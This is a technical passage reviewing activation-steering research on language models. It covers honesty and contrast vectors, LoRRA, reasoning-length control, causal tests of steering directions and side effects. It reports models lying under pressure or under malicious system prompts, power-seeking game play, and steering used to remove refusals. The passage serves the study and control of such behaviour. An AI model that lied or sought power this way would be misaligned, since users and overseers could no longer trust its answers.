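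*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested two similar rules for honesty. Both change only tokens whose score R·v is below a boundary m, which comes from a classifier trained on honest and dishonest replies. The first rule moves the score to a fixed target s among the honest examples. The second reflects the score across the boundary by adding 2α(m − R·v)v to the hidden state R, where α = 1 gives an exact mirror image. For example, if v = (1, 0), m = 0.5, s = 1.5 and α = 1, the first rule moves the hidden state (−2, 1) to (1.5, 1) and the second moves it to (3, 1). Both leave (2, 1) unchanged because its score is already above m.

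In Llama 3.3 70B, these rules and plain addition all restored much of the honesty that a malicious system prompt had suppressed. Plain addition damaged the model's other abilities the most and produced the most repetitive conversations. These results support steering selectively, although the direction came from a classifier rather than LAT.

### Contrast vectors

A reading vector is the same for every input, which is a drawback for steering because different inputs may need different changes. For example, being truthful may require contradicting the user about a medical myth but admitting ignorance about an obscure date. If the first calls for a shift of (1, 0) and the second for (0, 1), their average, (0.5, 0.5), is only partly right for either. The vector is also applied at full strength to inputs that need no change, which may be why Im and Li found that steering lowered the probability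 of the desired answer on questions where the model already favoured it.

The contrast vector is Zou and colleagues' first remedy. They run the model on the current input under two opposed prompts and subtract one set of hidden states from the other:

*v_ℓᶜ = R_ℓ(x⁺) − R_ℓ(x⁻)*

Here x⁺ is the input with "Give a truthful answer", x⁻ is the same input with "Give an untruthful answer", and R_ℓ returns the hidden states at layer ℓ. The researchers multiply the difference by a coefficient and add it to the hidden states for the ordinary input.

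They do this one layer at a time because a change at layer 8 also affects layer 11, so a contrast vector computed for layer 11 in advance would no longer match the activations there. They change the earliest chosen layer first, then compute the contrast vector for the next one with that change in place, and so on. In the 7B model, they changed every third layer from 8 to 29 with a coefficient of 0.25, a setting they chose using a few model-generated examples.

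The method needs two extra runs for every input, plus recomputation between layers, so it takes more than three times as much computing as an ordinary run. It doesn't need a stimulus set, PCA or a reading vector, which makes it an alternative to steering with LAT's vector.

### LoRRA

Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) avoids the extra cost by training the model to make the shift itself. It uses LoRA adapters, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

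*W′ = W + BA*

The researchers use rank 8, so B has eight columns and A has eight rows. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while its two adapter matrices contain 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. The researchers attach adapters only to the query and value matrices, two of the weight matrices in attention.

Each training example is an ordinary instruction and reply. The original model processes it under the truthful and the untruthful prompt, which gives a contrast vector, and under a neutral prompt, x. The target for each chosen layer is

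*t_ℓ = R_ℓ(M, x) + αv_ℓᶜ + βv_ℓʳ*

where M is the original model, vᶜ is the contrast vector, vʳ is an optional reading vector, and α and β set their strengths. The loss measures how far the adapted model M′ is from these targets:

*loss = Σ ‖m(R_ℓ(M′, x) − t_ℓ)‖₂*

The sum runs over examples and target layers. The mask m zeroes out every token before the reply, so only the reply's tokens contribute. The adapted model learns to produce, under a neutral prompt, the hidden states that the original model would have had after steering. Merging BA into W after training lets the model run at its normal speed.

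Training takes only 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each. For honesty, the researchers set α to 5 and β to 0, so the LAT vector had no influence on the result. The examples came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies, so the training included no information about TruthfulQA. The researchers also used Alpaca to compute the reading vector for the comparison.

### Results on TruthfulQA and in games

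The table gives percentage accuracy on TruthfulQA under standard scoring. The Activation Addition column gives results for a variant of Turner and colleagues' method that uses the difference between the two prompts' last-token hidden states as a fixed vector.

| LLaMA-2-Chat | No steering | Activation Addition | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 33.7 | 34.1 | 47.9 | 42.3 |
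| 13B | 35.9 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 54.0 | 47.5 |

The improvement of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA reported in the paper's introduction is the contrast vector's gain in the 13B model, from 35.9% to 54.0%. The reading vector gained 6.5 points in the same model and 3.1 in the 7B model, where it barely beat Activation Addition. LoRRA kept about two-thirds of the contrast vector's gain in both models with almost no extra compute per reply. The best honesty results in the paper that introduced LAT therefore came from methods that didn't use a LAT vector, so they are weak evidence that the vector is good for steering.

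The size of the contrast vector's gain supports the idea that the right shift depends on the input. But the contrast vector is also computed from prompts that instruct the model to be truthful and untruthful on each question, while the reading vector requires no such instructions at that stage. Zou and colleagues report that simply asking for a truthful answer did not raise accuracy under standard scoring, so subtracting the two prompts' activations must contribute something. It may cancel what the prompts share and leave mainly the effect of truthfulness.

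Since the model only ranks answers in this test, a higher score doesn't show that it would lie less when it writes its own answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) provides a better test. It asks neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else, and counts a lie only if the two answers conflict. LoRRA raised the honesty score by 6.6 points in Llama-2-7B and by 13.1 in Llama-2-13B, but both models still lied under pressure. In the 7B model, a system prompt asking for honesty helped more than LoRRA did.

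Zou and colleagues also tried LoRRA in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games in which the model chooses actions and can gain rewards by behaving badly. They trained adapters on the contrast between playing a "power-seeking and immoral" character and a "power-aversive and moral" one. The table shows averages over 30 games. Lower scores for power and immorality mean better behaviour.

| Model | Steering | Reward | Power | Immorality |
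|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Towards immorality | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B | Towards morality | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B | Towards immorality | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B | Towards morality | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Steering towards morality reduced both harmful scores by 4 to 7% without reducing the reward by more than 0.1. This is encouraging because the game rewards bad behaviour, so behaving better could have lowered the reward more. But the reductions are modest, and steering the 13B model the other way had little effect. The experiment also can't separate power-seeking from immorality, because the prompts always changed both together.

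### Making reasoning models think faster or slower

In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) show more clearly that a LAT vector can steer a model. They followed the LAT procedure closely and added the resulting vector directly to the hidden states to control the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought. This is useful because long chains take a lot of compute, and the effect is easy to check by counting tokens and marking the answers.

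The researchers first examined a 7B DeepSeek reasoning model's answers to 500 competition mathematics problems. The 100 shortest responses averaged 262.5 tokens and tended to start with "To" or "First". The 100 longest averaged 24,389 tokens and tended to start with "Okay" or "Alright". Making the model start with "To" shortened its responses by a factor of 5.4 across four benchmarks, while it kept about 60% of its original accuracy. The model could therefore already reason in two styles, and the researchers could produce both for the same question.

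They collected a fast and a slow response to each of 7,500 math training problems and kept the about 6,000 pairs in which both answers were correct. They then kept only the first two steps of each fast response and cut the slow one to a similar length. In one pair, the fast response immediately starts factoring a quadratic, while the slow response restates the problem and the definition of a prime number.

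This trimming removes several features that could otherwise have dominated the vector. A vector made from just the first token might have captured the difference between "To" and "Okay", and one made from complete responses might have captured the signal to stop thinking. Matching the lengths also stops the vector from tracking a token's position in the text. The researchers tested the alternatives on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With a coefficient of 4, the vector from trimmed pairs reduced the average response from 6,189 tokens to 5,016, compared with 5,693 for the first-token vector and 5,955 for the vector from complete thoughts.

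Lin and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of each trimmed response. They chose 4,000 pairs at random, subtracted slow from fast in half of them and fast from slow in the other half, and ran PCA on the differences to get a vector. They oriented it to point from slow to fast, and used the remaining 2,000 pairs to check how well it separated the two styles at each layer. Most other methods of this kind use the mean difference between verbose and concise reasoning, according to *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026).

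Separation was best in the later layers, with accuracy close to 100%. The researchers steered at layers 19 to 27 of 28 in the DeepSeek 7B model, 26 to 35 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, 44 to 63 of 64 in the DeepSeek 32B model, and 49 to 63 of 64 in QwQ-32B. They report leaving out each model's final layer to keep its output stable. At each steered layer, they added αv to the hidden state of every generated token. A positive α speeds up the model's thinking and a negative α slows it down.

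The table shows the average change in accuracy (in percentage points) and in tokens per response. The four benchmarks are the 500 competition problems, the 2024 AIME (a harder mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond, and LiveCodeBench (a set of programming tasks).

| Model | α = 8 | α = 4 | α = −4 | α = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | −2.3 / −2,493 | −1.1 / −1,154 | +1.7 / +1,607 | +1.3 / +2,170 |
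| Qwen3-8B | −2.1 / −1,100 | −1.4 / −575 | +1.2 / +726 | +1.1 / +1,264 |
| DeepSeek 32B | −6.7 / −3,080 | −3.3 / −1,681 | +2.0 / +2,104 | +1.4 / +3,000 |
| QwQ-32B | −1.3 / −1,295 | −0.2 / −878 | +1.1 / +858 | +0.9 / +1,241 |

The vector controls length in both directions in all four models. It also transfers, though imperfectly, beyond mathematics, the only subject in the stimuli. With α = 4, Qwen3-8B's accuracy hardly changed on the science questions but fell from 66.5% to 61.8% on the programming tasks.

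Steering can shorten reasoning without lowering accuracy. With α = 8, the DeepSeek 7B model used 30% fewer tokens on the AIME and scored 53.3%, compared with 52.5% without steering. The fast setting also beat cutting off the unsteered reasoning at the same length and requiring an answer, by an average of 8 to 11 points depending on α. But with α = 16, the DeepSeek 32B model's average accuracy fell by 24.9 points. The effect of the same α also varies widely between models. With α = 8, responses became 47% shorter in the DeepSeek 32B model but only 16% shorter in QwQ-32B.

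The gains from slower thinking are less certain. Lin and colleagues say that accuracy improves as the reasoning gets longer, but in all four models α = −6 produced longer responses than α = −4 and slightly lower average accuracy. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and several of the reported gains are smaller than that. The researchers sampled eight responses to every question, which reduces the random variation but doesn't increase the number of problems.

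Steering can also make output longer without adding reasoning. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered reasoning length with a different set of directions and found that length changed fairly smoothly up to a strength of 0.8. Beyond that, the extra text no longer reflected meaningful computation. At strengths up to 0.5, fewer than 1% of responses got stuck in loops.

### Changing speed within a single response

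A fixed α has the same weakness as any fixed vector, because it speeds up the hard steps along with the easy ones. Lin and colleagues therefore also varied α from token to token, using an estimate of how difficult the current step is. The estimate compares the model's final prediction for the next token with the predictions one gets by reading earlier layers as if they were the last:

*d_t = average over early layers ℓ of JSD(p_final, p_ℓ)*

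JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A large value means the later layers changed the prediction a lot, which the researchers take as a sign of difficulty. High values often occurred at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and at the start of calculations.

The program keeps the values for the last eight tokens and compares each new one with a threshold:

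*threshold = μ + λσ*

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those eight values, and λ is 1.5 or 2 depending on the model. If the new value is above the threshold, α drops to −4. Otherwise it rises by 2 with every token until it reaches 4. After a difficult token, α therefore takes the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so the model thinks more slowly than usual for only two tokens unless another difficult one follows.

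The table averages the results over the competition problems, the 2024 and 2025 AIME and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, adaptive | Tokens, original | Tokens, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 58.0 | 59.7 | 8,933 | 7,944 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.7 | 75.3 | 11,596 | 11,026 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 69.1 | 69.8 | 7,993 | 6,843 |
| QwQ-32B | 75.7 | 76.7 | 10,438 | 9,822 |

Every model became slightly more accurate while using fewer tokens, which no fixed α achieved on average across these four tests. But a fixed α of −4 is still better for the two larger models when accuracy matters more than token use. With it, the DeepSeek 32B model scored 71.8% and QwQ-32B scored 77.8%.

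The researchers also tested whether the difficulty estimate contributed to the results, by switching α between −4 and 4 at random in the DeepSeek 7B model. Random switching matched or slightly beat the original accuracy on three benchmarks but made the responses 13 to 17% longer. The adaptive version was more accurate than random switching on all three and shortened the responses by 8 to 13%, so the timing of the changes matters as well as their direction.

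## Testing whether the direction causes the behaviour

The vector for thinking speed separated fast from slow reasoning, and steering with it changed how long the model reasoned. Many vectors do only one of these, so a researcher who has found a vector that accurately detects a concept still has to test whether it influences the model's behaviour.

### Four tests

Zou and colleagues propose four kinds of experiment.

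| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Scores new texts with the vector | The vector tracks the concept or something that accompanies it |
| Manipulation | Adds or subtracts the vector and compares the output with a baseline | Moving hidden states along the vector changes the behaviour |
| Termination | Removes the hidden states' component along the vector and looks for a loss | The model needs that component |
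| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, restores only the component along the vector and looks for a return | That component is enough to bring the behaviour back |

"Representation Engineering" compares termination with lesion studies in neuroscience, and recovery with rescue experiments in genetics. Each test can mislead on its own. Removing a component may hurt performance only because it disturbs the model, or may have no effect because the model holds the same information along other directions.

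### Utility: five vectors and three tests

Zou and colleagues compared five ways of finding a utility direction in LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, using the pairs of scenarios from ETHICS. Three were PCA, k-means and the mean difference. The fourth trained a logistic regression classifier on labels and used its weights as the direction. The fifth, "prompt difference", subtracted the hidden state for the word "Hate" from the one for "Love".

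The correlation test measured how accurately each vector classified test scenarios. In the manipulation test, the model wrote 40 more tokens for each of 250 scenarios that had been cut off in the middle, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. A sentiment classifier rated both continuations, and the vector succeeded if the continuation with it added was more positive. The termination test measured how much accuracy dropped when the vector was projected out.

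The logistic regression vector classified best but steered worst, hardly changing the model's output, so classification accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to choosing a vector for steering. The prompt difference vector did well at classifying and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. PCA, k-means and the mean difference did well on all three tests (classification, steering and removal), and the mean difference did best overall.

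The manipulation test has two weaknesses. Sentiment is only a stand-in for utility, and "Love" minus "Hate" is close to a sentiment direction, which may be why it steered so well here. The test also compares adding the vector with subtracting it, so a vector that worked only when added, or only when subtracted, could pass. Zou and colleagues did not run the recovery test.

### Memorisation and the shuffled vector

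Their memorisation experiment has better controls. They computed one vector from famous quotations paired with imitations by GPT-4, and another from famous literary openings paired with imitations. They had LLaMA-2 13B complete more than 100 other well-known quotations. The table gives the percentage it completed word for word, which was 89.3% without steering. The shuffled vectors, the control mentioned earlier, have the same length as the originals.

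| Source of the vector | Shuffled vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 85.4 | 81.6 | 47.6 |
| Literary openings | 87.4 | 84.5 | 37.9 |

Only subtracting the vector has a large effect. The score was already near 90%, so adding the vector could not raise it much, and the small drop that follows may just reflect disturbance to the model. The vector from literary openings works even better on quotations than the vector from quotations does, so the effect doesn't depend on the format of the stimuli.

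The researchers also asked the model for the years of well-known historical events. Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy only from 97.2% to 96.2%, so the model had not simply lost its knowledge. But GPT-4 wrote the imitations, so they differ from the famous texts in authorship as well as in whether the model has memorised them. Subtracting the vector may therefore push the model towards GPT-4's style, which could make it reword quotations so that they no longer count as exact matches. The history questions can't rule this out, because a change in style wouldn't affect whether the model gives the right year.

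### What a recovery test requires

A recovery test is informative only if the researcher first removes more than v, such as every direction that carries the concept, and then restores v alone. If the researcher projects out only the component along v and then puts it back, the result is the original hidden state, so the behaviour returns regardless of what v represents.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, ran a related test of sufficiency. They gave a model one prompt, such as "Are there people?", and replaced the hidden state at one layer with an estimate of what it would have been under another, such as "How many people?". They then measured how closely the model's behaviour matched its behaviour under the second prompt. They also inserted the real hidden state from the second prompt, which sets an upper limit on what any estimate could achieve.

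The simplest estimate added one fixed vector to every hidden state, as steering does. Across six models and six datasets, this brought the models' behaviour closer to their behaviour under the second prompt. But only an affine map, which can also mix the hidden state's dimensions, nearly reproduced the inputs' arrangement relative to one another under the second prompt. A single vector can therefore be a partial cause of a behaviour.

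### Why a good detector can steer badly

A detector can use anything that helps separate two classes, including information about irrelevant variation. Suppose that a hidden state is (y + n, n), where y is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and n is unrelated noise. The difference between the class means is (1, 0), but the direction (1, −1) is a better detector because it cancels the noise, giving (y + n) − n = y. Adding (1, 0) to the state for a false statement gives the state for a true statement with the same noise. Adding (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which doesn't depend on whether the statement is true.

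Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions between these two extremes:

*w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ*

Here μ is the mean difference, Σ is the within-class covariance, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the position in the range. In the example, if n has variance 1, the formula gives (1 + λ, −1). This approaches the better detector as λ goes to zero and the direction of the mean difference as λ grows.

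The researchers compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that no direction could seem more effective just by disturbing the model more. They tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that steered best, and directions closer to the mean difference tended to steer better. For sentiment, a direction between the extremes steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference itself, although this gain shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matched texts for reading and steering.

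The example with noise doesn't guarantee this result, because the model's later layers could also subtract the second number from the first. A vector along (1, −1) would then affect them more than one of equal length along (1, 0). The experiments suggest that later layers mostly don't use these two concepts that way.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, analyse what the later layers do with a vector. For small changes, they write its effect on a concept as a product of three factors:

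*effect ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)*

The matrix J converts a small change in the hidden state into changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. The vector r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation both weight each token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much v changes the output at all. The second, responsiveness, measures whether the context allows the concept's tokens to become more likely. The third, alignment, measures whether the change favours those tokens over others. If v points in a direction that doesn't affect the later layers, capacity is low and steering fails, however accurately v detects the concept.

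Across 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it. Alignment varied with the context, so a vector could promote a concept in one text and suppress it in another. This may help explain anti-steerable inputs, on which a generally useful vector moves the output the wrong way. The measure works better for concepts with characteristic words, such as "cannot" for refusal, than for honesty, which has none.

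At a given hidden state, the output was sensitive to a median of about 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or roughly 1% of the state's dimensions. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than trained probes and 90% more than random directions. This weakens the usual comparison with a random vector of equal length, because a vector for an unrelated concept might also change the output more than a random one.

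Reading and steering need not conflict, however. When Shafran and Geva trained probes only within the sensitive directions, median steering performance improved by 17 to 118%, while accuracy in detecting the concept fell by only 3%.

### Vectors that steer backwards

Some vectors detect a concept accurately but consistently have the opposite of the intended effect when used for steering. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors in the outputs of attention heads. They computed mean differences for five concepts, including truthfulness and refusal, in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They then steered one accurate head at a time, trying more than 40 coefficients and discarding those that spoiled the output.

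For every pair of model and concept, Torop and colleagues found three vectors that suppressed the concept when added and promoted it when subtracted. One of them, for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B, detected the concept with an AUROC of 0.97. Yet the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the coefficient rose, and its highest value under subtraction was 0.5 above its lowest under addition. They selected the vectors on validation questions and confirmed the pattern on separate test questions. The 45 inverted vectors show that the problem occurs in many settings, but not how common it is, because the search was for the strongest cases.

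To predict which way a vector steers, they measured how adding it changed the concept's score in later heads that also detected the concept. Normal vectors usually raised the score, while inverted ones lowered it. The sign of the average change correctly classified 82% of the 90 vectors as normal or inverted, without the model having to generate any text.

They used this check to correct Inference-Time Intervention, the earlier method that steers several heads at once. Reversing the vectors that the check marked as inverted improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. All three exceptions were in Qwen.

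Inversion may be less common with LAT because it changes a whole layer's hidden states instead of single heads. But it can also happen with mean differences in hidden states. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a mean difference separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. The paper attributes this to the vector capturing differences in prompt structure instead of the mechanism behind refusal.

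The sign that LAT's labelling step assigns to a direction for reading may be wrong for steering, so a researcher has to check it by steering the model.

### The best layers for reading and steering

Researchers often steer at the layer where the vector best detects the concept. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice with emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. They located the layer where a probe detected emotions best and the layer where an emotion vector changed the model's writing most.

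| Model | Number of layers | Best for reading | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 |

The best layer for steering was always between about half and three-quarters of the way through the model, but the best layer for reading varied much more. The paper emphasises that steering can be 26 times stronger at the right layers. The next table shows the results behind this figure, measured as changes in how joyful an independent classifier rated Qwen's replies.

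| Layers steered | Joy vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 18 | +0.15 | −0.07 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 | −0.10 |

The 26-fold gap is between the effect of intervening on four layers and the effect of intervening on layer 27 alone. The effect at layer 18 alone is about seven times the effect at layer 27. Both ratios are unstable because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero. Layer 27 is also Qwen's last layer (numbering starts at 0), so no later layer can act on the change.

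Wang and colleagues attribute the result to when the model settles on a word. They applied Qwen's output step to each layer's hidden states to see which words those states made most likely. The emotion's name typically entered the top 50 at layer 23, shortly after the layers where steering worked best. The vector may therefore work best once the model represents the emotion well but before it settles on a word.

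A formula based on this idea found the right layer in Qwen and came within one layer in Phi-4, but was off by nine in MiniCPM. Steering four of MiniCPM's layers towards joy also had no clear effect, so the evidence for a common range of layers comes mainly from two models. Reading accuracy still correlated moderately with steering effect across layers (0.36 to 0.55). Reading accuracy can help narrow the search for a layer, but the final choice should depend on steering results.

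### Many vectors can have the same effect

Even if a vector steers well, this doesn't show that it is the model's one direction for the concept. Suppose that the later layers respond only to the first number in a hidden state. Adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) then have exactly the same effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state the general argument. If v₀ is a change that has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

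*J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv*

For small changes, we therefore cannot use the model's output to distinguish v from v + v₀. If any nonzero v₀ exists, there are infinitely many vectors that we cannot distinguish from v this way.

The two vectors can still rank hidden states in opposite orders. For example, the states (2, 0) and (1, 1) score 2 and 1 along (1, 0), but 2 and 6 along (1, 5). Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector detects the concept accurately, or vice versa.

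Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the argument on five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and had classifiers rate the resulting text. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference from ordinary steering was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. Text steered with mean-difference and PCA vectors also got similar ratings, although the two kinds of vector pointed in very different directions.

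These experiments are weaker evidence than the mathematics. They compare two steered outputs with each other, so two vectors that both had little effect would also count as equivalent. In a separate test on familiar kinds of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

The added vectors changed the models' raw token scores. For truthfulness in Qwen, the steering vector shifted the scores by 113 units, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length shifted them by another 118. The classifiers may have missed this change.

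Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one shifted the scores more than adding a perpendicular vector did. But replacement both removes one vector and adds another. If removal and addition had independent effects of equal size, addition alone would produce 1/√2, or 71%, of the shift from replacement. The measured ratios in Qwen are 67 to 73%, so they provide no evidence that the perpendicular vectors had an unusually small effect. The general argument still holds, but these results don't establish how many different vectors are equivalent in practice.

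### A checklist of controls

The following controls address the problems above. The researcher should choose the layer, sign and coefficient on validation data and keep the test data for the final comparison.

- Steer with several random vectors of the same length, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does in its study of the direction that controls a model's output language. Also try vectors for unrelated concepts, and compare them all at strengths that change neutral text equally.
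- Add and subtract the vector, and compare each result with the unsteered model. If both reduce the behaviour, the vector may just be disturbing the model. If the effects are reversed, change the sign for steering.
- Remove the component along the vector, and compare the loss with that from removing a random direction. Replacing the component with its average value, as *Steering the Language Axis* does, is safer than setting it to zero, which may be an unusual value for the model.
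- Swap the component between two matched inputs. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses this operation on pairs of questions that ask whether one thing causes another and the reverse. Each value then comes from a real hidden state.
- Test a task with a different format from the stimuli, and another task that should stay the same, like the questions about historical dates in the memorisation experiment.

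## Setting the strength and measuring side effects

A vector that passes these tests can still spoil a model's output if the researcher adds too much of it. Its effect depends on the combination of coefficient, layers and token positions, and settings that work well for one model rarely work well for another, as the experiments with thinking-speed vectors showed.

### Why the same coefficient can be mild or severe

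Hidden states differ greatly in length between layers. Dang and Ngo (2026) found in *Selective Steering* that in Qwen2.5-7B their length grows quickly in the early layers, levels off in the middle and grows steeply again near the output. Suppose a typical hidden state has length 10 at an early layer and 100 at a late one, and a researcher adds 8v to it at each layer, where v has length 1 and is at right angles to the hidden state.

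| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length before steering | 10 | 100 |
| Length after steering | 12.8 | 100.3 |
| Change in direction | 39° | 5° |
| Component along v after rescaling to length 1 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

The last row matters most, because attention and the MLP first rescale their input to a standard size. After rescaling, v is a large part of the input at the early layer but hardly changes the input at the late layer.

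To allow for this, the researcher can multiply a chosen fraction, such as 0.1, by the average length of the hidden states at each layer. That gives coefficients of 1 and 10 in the example. Equal fractions can still have different effects, because later layers respond to some directions more than others.

It also helps to compare the coefficient with the gap between the average scores of the positive and negative stimuli. If the averages are 3 and 1, a coefficient of 2 moves a typical negative example to the positive average. A coefficient of 10 moves it to 11, which is probably far outside the model's normal range.

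Shifts made at several layers also add up, because each layer adds its output to the list of numbers it receives. Adding 3v at each of layers 6, 8 and 10 amounts to a shift of 9v by layer 10 if v is the same direction at all three layers.

### Running the sweep

*SteeringSafety* tests every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth, with whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3. For a 32-layer model, this means nine layers and six non-zero coefficients, or 54 settings. It then keeps the setting that scores best on validation prompts.

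They also discard settings that disturb the model too much on ordinary instructions. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered and original next-token predictions, which is zero when the two are identical, and allow an average of at most 0.1.

The researcher must also decide whether to change all tokens, only those after the user's instruction, or only those the model generates. Changing the instruction's tokens may affect how the model interprets the request. *SteeringSafety* hypothesizes that steering only later tokens could reduce side effects. Problems may build up in long replies, because each new token can depend on earlier tokens that steering has already changed. The validation replies should therefore be as long as the ones people will use.

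Scoring only the target behaviour would favour settings that are too strong. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, have GPT-4o-mini rate each reply from 0 to 2 on three qualities: how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). They combine the ratings with a harmonic mean:

*overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)*

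The score is 0 if any rating is 0, so a reply rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33.

The harmonic mean should be calculated for each reply before averaging. Suppose half the replies express the concept in gibberish (2, 2, 0) and the other half are fluent but ignore the concept (0, 2, 2). The average ratings are 1, 2 and 1, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, even though no reply is usable.

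The overall score doesn't cover unrelated abilities, so the sweep also needs a task with known answers, such as mathematics problems. The researcher can decide in advance the largest acceptable drop in accuracy on that task, then choose the best-scoring setting that stays within it. That setting should then stay fixed. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests steering methods this way, without retuning for each scenario, because a deployed system can't run a new sweep for every kind of prompt.

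### What breaks as the strength rises

Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including LAT, on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They used up to 500 concepts and tried 14 strengths from 0.2 to 5 for LAT and most other vectors. They tracked concept expression and eleven possible side effects, covering relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, bias, truthfulness and refusals.

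Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. In the smaller model, steering with the mean difference at its best overall strength raised concept expression by 0.31 points on the 2-point scale, but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. A-PSR, a trained method that adjusts its strength at each token, raised concept expression by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48 but fluency by only 0.07, so text can stay fluent while becoming less relevant to the question. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects on average.

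LAT improved the overall score by less than 0.1 in the smaller model, too little for Yang and colleagues to include it in their more detailed comparison. However, they steered only at layer 20, which they chose to match several trained methods, and LAT might have done better at another layer. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one.

In the smaller model, steering with small positive coefficients raised accuracy for some methods on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge unrelated to the steered concepts. Reversing the vectors removed these gains or turned them into losses. Side effects can therefore depend on what the vector represents, not just on how much it disturbs the model.

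At high strengths, the output may also get stuck in loops. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, is a poor test for loops on its own, because a phrase that has already appeared ten times is easy to predict. Dang and Ngo also count repeated four-word sequences, look for characters from the wrong script, and compress the text with gzip. Repetitive text shrinks much more than normal writing, so compression can reveal loops of any length.

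### Changes in behaviours nobody meant to touch

Steering can also change behaviours that have no obvious connection to the vector, as when Zou and colleagues' happiness vector weakened refusals. *SteeringSafety* measures these side effects for LAT and four other methods in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers steer each model to remove refusals or to reduce one of two kinds of hallucination or one of two kinds of bias. They then test the steered model on 18 datasets, most of which are unrelated to the targeted behaviour.

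They use two measures, where y is the original score on a dataset and y′ is the score after steering:

*effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets*

*entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over the other datasets)*

Raising a target score from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so effectiveness is 0.5. Changes of +0.10, 0 and −0.10 on three other datasets give an entanglement of 0.08. Improvements also count as side effects because the entanglement formula squares each change. However, harmful changes made up 84% of the total in a separate analysis that left out political views.

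The table gives entanglement in percentage points from that analysis, averaged over methods and models.

| Area affected | Removing refusals | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour, such as flattering the user | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Truthfulness | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

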